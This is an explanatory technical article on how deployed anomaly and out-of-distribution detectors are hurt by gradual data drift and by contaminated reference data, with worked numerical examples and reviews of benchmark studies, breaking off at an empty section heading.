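# How deployed anomaly and novelty detectors cope with gradual drift and contaminated data

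## How a detector decides that something is abnormal

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit the pattern of normal data. Banks run anomaly detectors on card payments, network operators on traffic, and plant engineers on sensor readings. Developers of machine-learning systems run them alongside classifiers to catch inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Examples of real anomalies are scarce in most of these settings, and a new fault or attack may not resemble earlier ones. Detectors therefore usually model normal data alone and raise an alarm when a new observation differs enough from that model.

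The method needs a good sample of normal data, and normal data must not change afterwards. Both conditions can fail once a detector is deployed. Normal data gradually drift away from the sample as machines wear and users change their habits, and unnoticed anomalies get into the data the detector learns from. The amount of harm depends on how the detector turns data into alarms.

### From reference data to alarm

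The reference data define what is normal for the detector. An engineer uses them to fit a scoring function, which gives each input an anomaly score. A higher score means the input is less like normal data, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers often keep two sets of reference data, training data for fitting the scoring function and threshold data for choosing the threshold, because a model tends to give its own training data scores that are too low.

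*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as points where the probability density of normal data, p⁺(x), is at most τ, a threshold small enough that normal data seldom fall below it. The negative logarithm, −log p⁺(x), rises as the density falls, so it can serve as the anomaly score. The definition assumes that most normal data lie in some bounded region, as about 95% of a standard normal distribution lies between −1.96 and 1.96. It does not assume that anomalies are concentrated in any region. p⁺ is unknown except in a few cases, such as when it follows from laws of physics, and estimating a whole density takes a great deal of data. Many detectors therefore compute a quantity that is easier to estimate and should rank inputs in roughly the same order.

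The simplest anomaly score is based on distance: an input far from its nearest neighbours in the reference data scores high. The local outlier factor refines this by dividing the average density around the neighbours by the density around the input itself. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly, choosing a random feature and a random split value each time, until each point is alone. According to *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, anomalies take fewer splits to isolate, so a low average number of splits across the forest's trees means a high score.

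Detectors based on reconstruction error compress an input and then rebuild it. Principal component analysis does this by projecting the input onto a few directions, and an autoencoder, which is a neural network, does a similar job. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) describes the resulting score as the difference between the original and the rebuilt data, which is large for inputs that break the normal pattern. A detector built around a classifier can instead use the classifier's own confidence, which takes even less computation. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the field's origin to this baseline, which treats an input as probably unfamiliar when the classifier assigns a low probability to its most likely class.

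The threshold usually comes from reference scores as well. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026), on a detector for ship tracks, sets it at the mean of the training scores plus five standard deviations, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. An exact normal distribution would give about three false alarms in ten million normal inputs. But squared errors cannot be negative and often have a long right tail, so the real rate may well be higher. For a monitor of neutron flux in the SAFARI-1 research reactor, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) tries thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the normal scores and keeps the one with the best F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate. Calculating F1 requires labelled anomalies, which many operators lack. *Unified Taxonomy for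 Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists peaks-over-threshold, which draws on extreme value theory, as one of the most common choices for time series. With all these rules, a fault in the reference scores carries over into the threshold.

### Counting the errors at one threshold

Three rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. The detection rate, which much of the literature calls recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies. Precision differs from the other two in depending on how common anomalies are. With anomaly share π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

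precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

In a simple example, a monitor's scores on normal inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores on anomalies follow N(4,1), and one input in 1,000 is anomalous. The engineer sets the threshold at 2.326, the 99th percentile of the normal scores, so the false-alarm rate is 1%. The threshold is 1.674 standard deviations below the mean anomaly score, so the detection rate is about 95%.

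Even with those figures, most alarms are false. In a million inputs, the monitor catches 953 of the 1,000 anomalies but also raises an alarm on 9,990 of the 999,000 normal inputs. Precision is therefore 953 / 10,943, or about 9%. At one input a minute, the operator would get about 14 false alarms a day and fewer than two real ones.

A higher threshold trades missed anomalies for precision:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision | False alarms per million inputs | Missed anomalies per million inputs |
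|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 1% | 95% | 9% | 9,990 | 47 |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 82% | 45% | 999 | 181 |
| 3.719 | 0.01% | 61% | 86% | 100 | 389 |

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that where intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits a detector's performance. In the example, a perfect detection rate at the first threshold would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it to 45%, even though the monitor then misses more anomalies. Sankararaman, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *FITNESS*, a study of anomaly detection on data streams, warn that alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent alerts, leads users to switch a detector off.

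The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed anomaly would do. Ruff and colleagues would accept more false alarms in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where that harm is large, and fewer in monitoring tasks that produce a lot of data.

### Judging a detector over all thresholds

Researchers often compare detectors using measures that do not depend on a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. The precision-recall curve plots precision against detection rate, and the area under it, AUPRC, is in effect the precision averaged over all detection rates.

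For the monitor above, AUROC is about 0.998 and AUPRC about 0.77. They differ so much because the ROC curve divides false alarms by the very large number of normal inputs, so 9,990 false alarms become a false positive rate of 0.01. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is closer to what an operator experiences. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue on these grounds that ROC plots can mislead when positives are rare. They also point out that random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which is 0.001 here, so 0.77 is much better than it might look beside 0.998.

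It has become common to conclude that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They write the two measures in matching form, with t standing for the score of a randomly drawn anomaly and F(t) for the false-alarm rate at threshold t:

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · E[F(t) / P(score > t)]

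The only difference that depends on the detector is the divisor, the share of all inputs that score above t. In the running example, this share is about 1.1% at a threshold of 2.326 and about 0.05% at a threshold of 4, so AUPRC gives a false alarm at the higher threshold roughly twenty times the weight. AUPRC therefore favors detectors with few false alarms among their highest-scoring inputs. They consider it suited to tasks in which false alarms are much more harmful than misses. They recommend AUROC when misses are more harmful, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how harmful each kind of error is.

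The objection is sound, but there is still a case for AUPRC when anomalies are rare and somebody has to investigate every alarm, because only the highest scores are then worth investigating. Many deployed monitors are used this way. McDermott and colleagues also caution that tuning for AUPRC can favour the group in which positives are more common. A team that tunes a single monitor for a fleet of machines could therefore improve it mainly on the machines that fail most often.

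AUPRC is also hard to compare between datasets, because it depends on the share of anomalies in the test set. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) leaves it out of its experiments partly for this reason. If one input in ten were an anomaly instead of one in 1,000, the monitor above would have a precision of 91% at the same threshold, with no change to its scores. A test set with few anomalies also gives only a rough estimate of the precision-recall curve. AUPRC is therefore a useful guide to performance in deployment only if the test set contains about the same share of anomalies as the live stream will.

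Papers on detectors built around classifiers often report FPR@95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. In the running example, it is just under 1%. It is worth checking which class a paper counts as positive, because the choice changes both FPR@95 and AUPRC. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such detectors, counts the unfamiliar inputs as positive. Yang and colleagues describe anomaly-detection benchmarks that count the normal ones.

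### Three detection tasks

The terms anomaly, outlier and novelty overlap, and Ruff and colleagues use them interchangeably because the detection methods are essentially the same. It is more useful to distinguish detection problems by the state of the reference data.

In outlier detection, scikit-learn's term for anomaly detection on unlabelled data, the training set contains some of the anomalies that the detector should find. The detector has to fit the densest region of the data and ignore the rest. This fails if the anomalies form a dense cluster of their own, because the detector then mistakes the cluster for normal data.

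Builders train a novelty detector on data they assume to be clean, then use it to judge new inputs. It can detect even a dense cluster of new anomalies, provided the cluster lies where the training data were sparse. Its weakness is that the training data may not be clean. Ruff and colleagues note that people rarely have a dataset in which they are confident every example is normal, and that most such datasets are better described as mostly normal.

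Methods differ in how much they depend on clean training data, and the sources do not fully agree on which ones need it. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) lists deep one-class and reconstruction methods as needing clean data. It lists isolation forests, neighbour distances and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, as not needing it. According to the scikit-learn guide, however, the one-class support vector machine is sensitive to outliers and needs careful tuning to cope with them. "Does not need clean data" is therefore best read as meaning that people use the method without cleaning the data first, though outliers may still affect the results.

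An out-of-distribution detector is a novelty detector attached to a classifier. It should flag inputs that belong to none of the classifier's fixed set of classes, such as a photograph of an apple sent to a classifier of vehicles and animals. This is a semantic shift. A covariate shift changes how often different inputs occur, but not the correct label for each. For example, blurry photographs of dogs may become more common, but they should still be labelled as dogs. Zhang and colleagues count these photographs as in-distribution, so an alarm on one is a false alarm. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may have to reject anything that deviates from its training data. The builders of a monitor must decide whether it should flag covariate shifts before they can measure its false-alarm rate.

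### Where drift and contamination enter

Drift is a change in the distribution of normal data over time. Contamination is the presence of unlabelled outliers in the reference data or the stream, and its rate, ε, is the share of points that are outliers.

Drift and contamination can both affect the training data. A training set that spans two years may hold several versions of normal, so the fitted model accepts a wider range than is normal at any one moment. The model also learns to treat a slow bearing failure as normal if the training set includes readings from the failing bearing.

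Drift and contamination can also make the threshold wrong, even when the scoring function is sound. If an engineer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of January's scores, the share of normal inputs that exceed it in June may not be 1%. Anomalies in the data used to set the threshold push it up, because they tend to have the highest scores, to which percentile rules and standard deviations are most sensitive.

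In the live stream, drift changes the scores of normal inputs while the threshold stays fixed. The stream also contains the anomalies that the monitor is meant to find. These can harm the detector only if it learns from the stream.

A fixed detector trains on an initial batch and then keeps its parameters. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "online" method. The initial batch has no labels and may itself contain anomalies. After training, the detector may still use a window of recent observations to compute each score, so an outlier can disturb a few scores before it drops out of the window, but it does not change the model or the threshold.

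An updating detector, which Parrino and colleagues call "streaming", may revise its model after each score, using the live stream as reference data. It can follow drift, but it can also absorb the anomalies it has just scored into its model. In the procedure that Sankararaman and colleagues study, the detector instead re-estimates its parameters from all observations so far, including the newest one, before scoring that observation. An anomaly can therefore shift the estimate of normal used to score it, and the detector receives no feedback to correct the estimate.

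## Slow drift in ordinary data

The data that a fixed detector monitors keep changing after engineers set it up. A pump runs warmer in August than in January, and a software update changes how often a server contacts other machines, although nothing is wrong with either. How much harm this does depends on what has changed and how the change affects the anomaly scores.

### What can change, and how fast

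Let x be an input and y its correct label. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), the probability of each input, and P(y|x), the probability of each label given that input. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, follow earlier work in defining two changes between training and use. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same, so the same input now has a different correct label.

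A monitor might use a pump's load and vibration to judge whether its bearing is healthy. If the plant runs the pump at full load more often, high readings become more common, but a given pair of readings still indicates the same bearing condition. This is called covariate shift. If engineers remount the pump on softer supports, a vibration that used to indicate a worn bearing may now be normal, which is a change in the input-label relation. *Enhancing IoT Network Security with Concept Drift-Aware Unsupervised Threat Detection* (Agate, De Paola and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined case in which a monitor has learned that a health device repeating the same out-of-range reading may carry malware. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many patients have unusual but stable readings for weeks, and the monitor could mistake their devices for infected ones.

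Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define semantic shift as the appearance of labels that had zero probability in training. Tian and colleagues include this case under "concept shift". They also relax the requirement that the input distribution P(x) stay the same, because new kinds of object usually bring some change in the images.

Researchers who study data streams use different names. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call a change in P(x) alone virtual drift and a change in P(y|x) real drift, and allow for both at once. These categories can be hard to apply. In their card fraud example, new holiday spending habits are real drift and fraudsters' new tactics are virtual drift. The opposite reading is at least as natural, because holidays change which purchases people make, while a new tactic can turn an innocent pattern into a sign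 of fraud.

Khan and Sadaoui also sort drifts by how they unfold over time. A sudden drift happens at one moment, for instance when a new regulation takes effect. In an incremental drift, the data pass slowly through intermediate states, as when a climate changes. They use "gradual" only for a drift in which old and new states coexist and the new one takes a growing share. A recurrent drift returns the data to an earlier state. If this happens at fixed intervals, as in the daily rhythm of an office network, the drift is periodic and engineers can plan for it.

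Incremental change and a growing mixture are both gradual drift in the broad sense, because both alter the distribution in many small steps. But they affect a detector differently. Suppose an operator updates 20 of 1,000 devices each week, and the update lifts a device's typical anomaly score from 0 to 4. With the threshold of 2.326 from the earlier example, 95% of readings from updated devices raise an alarm from the first day. The overall false-alarm rate goes from 1% to about 3% in the first week, and an operator can find the cause because all the increase comes from 20 devices. If all 1,000 devices wear slowly instead, every score rises a little and no device stands out.

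### When abnormal means rare

These definitions take the correct label as given. For an anomaly detector, the label is "normal" or "anomalous", and Ruff and colleagues define x as anomalous if p⁺(x), the density of normal data at x, is at most τ. So the correct label for x can change when p⁺ changes.

If normal readings follow N(0,1) and a reading is anomalous when its density is below τ = 0.058, the density at ±1.96, then a reading of 2.5 (density 0.018) is anomalous and a reading of −1.5 (density 0.130) is normal. After the mean drifts to 1, the two readings swap densities and therefore labels. Both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed, so the drift is not covariate shift, which requires P(y|x) to stay fixed. Under a density definition of anomaly, pure covariate shift can change the densities of inputs only if none of them crosses τ. This matters in practice because reweighting the reference data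 to match the current mix of inputs corrects only for covariate shift.

One solution is to base the label on something other than density, such as the state of the bearing, the origin of the traffic or the object in the photograph. Covariate shift is then well defined, and an alarm on a healthy pump is a false alarm however unusual the reading. But somebody has to establish the label, and for images the choice of label is also open to argument. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. The cat is a new class if the classifier has in effect learned "dog", but a familiar class with a new appearance if it has learned "animal".

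The OpenOOD v1.5 paper uses two definitions of out-of-distribution data. Its formal definition covers any distribution with almost all of its probability where the reference distribution has practically none. Heavily blurred pictures of dogs could qualify if the training set had no such pictures. The benchmark itself goes by label, so blurred dogs count as in-distribution if dogs are a training class. If a builder uses a density-based detector but counts its errors by label, the two definitions will probably disagree on some images.

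### Stale thresholds and lost rankings

Drift can harm a fixed detector in two ways. If scores shift but anomalies still score higher than normal inputs, the threshold is out of date and a new one fixes the problem. If normal inputs come to score as high as anomalies, or higher, the ranking fails and no threshold works well.

The running example shows both. Normal scores follow N(0,1), anomaly scores follow N(4,1), and one input in 1,000 is an anomaly. The threshold is 2.326, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% before any drift. The last column of the table gives the detection rate after an engineer has reset the threshold to restore that rate.

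| Change in mean score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Precision | AUROC | Detection rate after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% | 9% | 0.998 | 95% |
| Normal and anomalies +1 | 9% | 99.6% | 1% | 0.998 | 95% |
| Normal and anomalies −1 | 0.04% | 75% | 63% | 0.998 | 95% |
| Normal only +1 | 9% | 95% | 1% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Normal only +4 | 95% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1% |

An upward drift of one standard deviation in normal scores is easy to notice once it is complete. At one input a minute, the operator gets about 133 false alarms a day instead of 14, and only one alarm in a hundred is real. If the anomalies' scores have risen by the same amount, resetting the threshold restores the old performance. If only the normal scores have risen, the gap between the two groups has narrowed, so resetting the threshold returns the false alarm rate to 1% but leaves a quarter of the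 anomalies undetected.

The downward drift is more dangerous because operators who judge the monitor by its nuisance alarms would think it had improved. Alarms fall from about 16 a day to fewer than two, and most of the remaining ones are real. But the monitor now misses 250 anomalies in every million inputs, up from 47. This can happen when a machine runs more smoothly than it did when engineers collected the reference data, so a fault must be larger for its score to reach the old threshold.

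Gradual upward drift is also hard to notice at first. If the mean normal score rises by 0.01 a day, the false-alarm rate goes from 1% to 1.03% on the first day, or from 14.4 false alarms to 14.8. Chance alone moves the daily count by about four in either direction. After a month the rate is 2.1%, and after a hundred days it is 9%. Comparing each day only with the day before may never show a clear change, so detecting the drift early requires a test that accumulates evidence over time.

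AUROC does not show whether a threshold is out of date, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score does not change their order. Pooling data from different periods hardly helps. If half of a test set dates from before a +1 drift in both groups and half from after it, the pooled AUROC is still 0.995, although the false-alarm rate at the deployed threshold has risen ninefold. FPR@95 does not reveal the problem either, because researchers reset its threshold for each test set. Only error rates measured at the deployed threshold, period by period, will show that it is out of date.

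A low AUROC after drift, by contrast, is good evidence that the ranking has got worse. Most experiments on drift and fixed detectors report AUROC, so they provide much more evidence about worsened rankings than about stale thresholds, on which they provide very little.

### Image detectors on altered but familiar inputs

Researchers have studied covariate shift most closely in detectors attached to image classifiers. Early benchmarks either left out altered images or treated them as unfamiliar. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) added altered images of known classes to the test and counted them as normal, which they call full-spectrum detection.

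In their digits experiment, a small network learned from 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The normal test inputs were 10,000 more MNIST digits and 35,330 digits in other styles, from postal handwriting and photographs of house numbers. The unfamiliar inputs included letters and pictures of clothes. The baseline detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), used the classifier's confidence. With only MNIST digits as normal inputs, its AUROC was 0.89 against letters and 0.99 against clothes. When the digits in other styles were included, those figures fell to 0.33 and 0.40. An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards, so the detector usually rated a letter as more normal than a digit.

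These figures depend on the mix of test inputs, because 78% of the normal ones were restyled. If both results come from the same network, an AUROC of 0.89 on plain digits and 0.33 overall implies about 0.17 on restyled digits. If only 5% of the normal digits were restyled, the overall AUROC would be about 0.85. A single overall AUROC can therefore also stay high when the detector ranks a small part of the data badly.

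Yang, Zhou and Liu think existing detectors rely too heavily on covariate shift to recognise new classes. To test this, they built a score from the means and standard deviations of features in the network's first layer, which reflect an image's style and hardly any of its content. On the standard test, which has no restyled digits, this score separated digits from letters and from clothes with AUROCs above 0.99, so a detector could do almost perfectly on that test without recognising digits.

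Their remedy is a score called SEM, which subtracts the style part:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

x stands for features from the top of the network and xₙ for the style features, and a high score means that the input looks normal. The formula assumes that style and content are independent. In the full-spectrum test against letters, SEM's AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.33 for MSP. In the standard test against pictures of textures, SEM's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.99 for MSP. SEM discards style information, which is useful when unfamiliar inputs look different from normal ones.

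The paper also includes a medical test, using a classifier that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. X-rays from two other sources counted as normal. Against CT scans, MSP's AUROC was 0.11. This suggests that a new scanner could cause problems for a hospital's detector, but the evidence is limited because the other two sources supplied only 375 X-rays, all from positive cases.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in OpenOOD v1.5, with a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They drew their altered images from three datasets. ImageNet-C supplies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five severities. ImageNet-R shows the classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a fresh sample of photographs. The unfamiliar images were the same with and without the altered ones, so the difference in AUROC comes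 from the normal side alone. On the harder group of unfamiliar images the results were:

| Detector | AUROC, standard test | AUROC, altered images counted as normal |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 |
| MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 |

Most detectors lost more than 0.10. MOS, which groups the classes into broader families, lost the least. Training the classifier on artificially distorted copies of its images also helped. One such procedure, AugMix, raised SHE from 0.612 to 0.697, the best full-spectrum result on this group. Such training in effect widens the reference data in advance, which is sensible where the likely changes are known, such as fog or a dirty lens, but may help less with unforeseen changes.

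In such tests, the unfamiliar images also differ in style from the training images, so a detector may score well by detecting the difference in style rather than the new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to prevent this. It has 31,807 images from 637 new classes, taken from the larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed classes that overlapped with known ones, partly by hand. Human labellers cannot reliably tell "violin" from "viola", for instance.

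They then ran nine detectors on 13 networks. On an older set of unfamiliar images, the detector ASH-B had an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.846 for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 0.795 and MSP scored 0.798, and no detector beat MSP by as much as 0.01. Most of the apparent progress since MSP therefore seems to have come from sensitivity to style. That sensitivity makes detection worse when familiar classes change their appearance. With ImageNet-R as the normal data and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data, MSP scored 0.480 and ViM, a newer detector, scored 0.359.

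Two smaller experiments point the same way. The first used a single photograph of an ostrich, chosen as an illustration. ViM rated it as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images before zooming in, but only 62% afterwards, although the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. The second attached detectors to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These detectors performed at about chance level on ImageNet-OOD, but they still tended to treat blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so some of the reaction to blur and noise evidently has nothing to do with what a classifier has learned.

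These tests date from 2022 and 2023, but researchers still use the full-spectrum setting. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes it and finds that a variant of ASH outperforms comparable methods, including the paper's own. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that earlier full-spectrum tests altered the familiar images without matching the style of the unfamiliar ones. Its benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, matches the styles of the two sets. This is closer to many deployments, since rain on a camera lens blurs both known and unknown vehicles.

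*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream in which familiar and unfamiliar images change together, under 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. Detectors that compare inputs with stored training statistics fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. The researchers then used the true labels to find each group's average position among the network's internal features, and scored inputs along the line between the two averages. This score remained highly accurate under every corruption, which shows that the features still separated the two groups and that only the old scoring rule had failed.

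A new scoring function can therefore sometimes recover a lost ranking, even where a new threshold would not help. A live monitor has no true labels, so DART, the paper's method, estimates the two averages from the unlabelled stream. On one benchmark it improved AUROC by 0.15 over established detectors. But in the main tests half of every batch was unfamiliar, which makes the second average much easier to estimate than it would be for a monitor that sees one anomaly in 1,000 inputs.

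### Whether an alarm on a blurred dog is an error

All the full-spectrum results count an alarm on a blurred dog as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. They add that systems commonly withhold the classifier's answer when the detector raises an alarm, so a needless alarm discards an answer that may be right.

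The opposing view, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call failure detection, treats an input as normal if the classifier labels it correctly and abnormal otherwise, whatever the cause. An alarm on a blurred image of a dog is therefore correct if the classifier labels it a cat. Several groups argued for this rule in 2022 and 2023 because they saw a detector's purpose as making the classifier safer to use.

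The same detector scores differently on the same images depending on whether it is judged on finding new classes or on finding the classifier's failures. With ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, MSP's AUROC was 0.480 for new classes and 0.761 for failures, while ViM's was 0.359 and 0.671. Many of the alarms counted as false when the target was new classes must therefore have fallen on images that the classifier got wrong.

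OpenOOD's figures support the same conclusion. The classifier was right on 76% of the ordinary test images and on 54% once the altered images were included, so its accuracy on the altered images alone was below 54%. It therefore got more than 46% of them wrong, and an alarm on those would have been justified. This weakens the claim that such alarms are simply errors, but it doesn't show that they are all useful. The classifier recognised some of the altered images, and a detector that reacts to blur itself will flag those too.

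The better rule depends on what happens after an alarm. If the alarm sends the picture to staff who are looking for new classes to add, flagging a blurred dog wastes their time. If it hands control to a human driver, a misclassified dog is as serious as an unknown animal, so failure detection is the more relevant measure. MSP, the oldest method, beat all eight newer detectors in every failure-detection comparison that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran. A change detector is also useful because, if a lens fogs over, one message about the camera is more helpful than a separate alarm for each photograph.

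Researchers have not settled on whether altered images of known classes count as out-of-distribution. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats them as in-distribution in one experiment and calls them "closed-set OOD" in a variant of it. A reader can learn little from a false-alarm rate in this literature without knowing how the researchers classed such images.

### Ten years of network traffic

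Detectors without a classifier also struggle with covariate shift. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that image detectors trained only on normal examples become ineffective under new lighting, poses or backgrounds. Standard techniques for making classifiers robust did not transfer well, because they need labelled examples and there were no labelled anomalies. But in all of these image tests researchers introduce the change at once, often severely, so the results show what accumulated drift can do but not how long it takes.

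Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, used network traffic that had changed naturally. It covers November 2006 to December 2015 and comes from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University, machines that pose as ordinary computers to attract attackers. Over such a period users come and go, software changes, and attackers move on to new weaknesses. The researchers trained detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them separately on other traffic from those years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015. The detectors included isolation forests, the local outlier factor, one-class support vector machines and several deep-learning methods.

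The detectors performed worse the further the test data was from the training years, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015 all of them did worse than random guessing. To find out why, the study measured how far apart the years were using optimal transport, which calculates the least effort needed to turn one dataset into another. Normal traffic generally moved further from the training data as the years passed, but the attacks of 2014 and 2015 lay close to the normal traffic of the training years.

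That second finding explains the reversed ranking. Drift in normal data was only part of the problem, because the attacks had changed too. Connections that would have been ordinary in 2008 were more likely to be hostile in 2015, so the relation between inputs and labels had changed. A new threshold could not have corrected this. Refitting the detector on recent normal traffic might have, if that traffic had moved far enough from the region that the attacks now occupied.

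The experiment is a limited guide to other monitors. Legitimate users have little reason to contact a honeypot, so 89.5% of the traffic in the dataset is anomalous, whereas most monitors see mostly normal data. The experiment used AUROC and the areas under precision-recall curves, none of which involves a fixed threshold, so the results cannot show when a deployed detector's false-alarm rate would have become unacceptable. That could have happened in the first months of 2011, while the ranking was still good. Performance on a new year also proved difficult to predict from the changes in individual features.

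Dragoi and colleagues also tried a training method that accounts for drift. It uses distillation, in which one model learns partly by imitating another, and it improved results by up to 3% on average over ordinary training. That gain is useful in the early years, but it would not fix a detector that ranks attacks below normal traffic.

*Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with AnoShift, is a similar study of images. It used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in many places. A detector should ignore a change of place and react to a change of content. Telling the models during training which environment each picture came from improved the baseline score by 8.7%. Engineers often have comparable information about their reference data, such as the machine, season and software version behind each reading,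 and can easily record it before the data start to drift.

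## Outliers in the data that defines normal

Contaminated reference data misrepresent what is normal from the start, unlike sound data that drift later makes out of date. The harm depends on the contamination rate, where the outliers lie, and how the detector estimates what is normal.

### The Huber model

The usual mathematical description of contamination comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who published it in 1964. The reference data follow the distribution

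P = (1 − ε)F + εH,

where F is the distribution of normal data, H is the distribution of outliers and ε is the contamination rate. Each observation comes from F with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε. H can be any distribution at all. The engineer sees only the mixture and usually does not know ε either. The model says nothing about the order in which observations arrive, so a moving stream needs a fuller description.

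Outliers can be scattered or clustered. Scattered outliers have unrelated causes, such as occasional sensor glitches, and lie far from one another. They mainly inflate the estimated spread of normal data. Clustered outliers resemble one another because they share a cause, such as one type of fault or one attack tool. A cluster on one side of the normal data inflates the estimated spread and also pulls the estimated centre towards itself.

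### How outliers hide other outliers

A detector can estimate normal by the mean and standard deviation of its reference data and raise an alarm when a reading is more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. If the reference data are clean and follow N(0,1), as in the running example, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the detector catches 95% of anomalies from N(4,1).

Now suppose 5% of the reference data are outliers from N(4,1), the same kind of anomaly the detector should find. The mean rises to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the variance to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 1.76, so the standard deviation is 1.33. The alarm level is then 0.2 + 2.326 × 1.33, or about 3.29, and the detection rate falls to 76%.

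More extreme outliers do more damage. If the 5% come from N(10,1), the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 2.40, which puts the alarm level at 6.08. The detector still catches nearly every anomaly from N(10,1), but only 2% of those from N(4,1). Statisticians call it masking when some outliers distort the estimate of normal so much that others no longer stand out. Scattering the outliers hardly helps here, because with half of them around 10 and half around −10, the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation is 2.45, and the detection rate for anomalies from N(4,1) is still below 5%.

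Operators may not notice masking, because it also reduces false alarms. The false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.05% in the first case and to practically zero in the second. As with downward drift, the monitor raises fewer alarms while missing more anomalies.

A large enough cluster can even hide itself. If a tight cluster lies at distance D from the centre of normal data, its own standardised distance from the contaminated mean is

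D(1 − ε) / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)D²).

The cluster's z-score grows with its distance D from the normal readings but never exceeds √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the cluster's share of the reference data. This limit is 4.36 when ε is 5% and 2 when ε is 20%. Once ε exceeds about 15.6%, the limit is below the detector's threshold of 2.326, and the detector cannot flag the cluster however extreme its readings are.

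Outliers can also cause the opposite error, swamping, in which normal points raise alarms because outliers have distorted the estimate. For example, a detector might use principal component analysis on data whose normal readings have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction. If it keeps one component, that component is the wide direction, so the reconstruction error is the deviation in the narrow one. A threshold of 2.576 on that error gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

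If 5% of the readings then move 20 units out in the narrow direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 20, which exceeds the 9 in the other. The analysis now keeps the formerly narrow direction and measures errors in the wide one. At the old threshold, 39% of normal readings and 39% of outliers raise an alarm. The outliers no longer stand out because the component that the analysis keeps reproduces exactly what made them unusual. Resetting the threshold would fix the false alarms, but the outliers still wouldn't rank above normal readings.

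### Estimates that resist outliers

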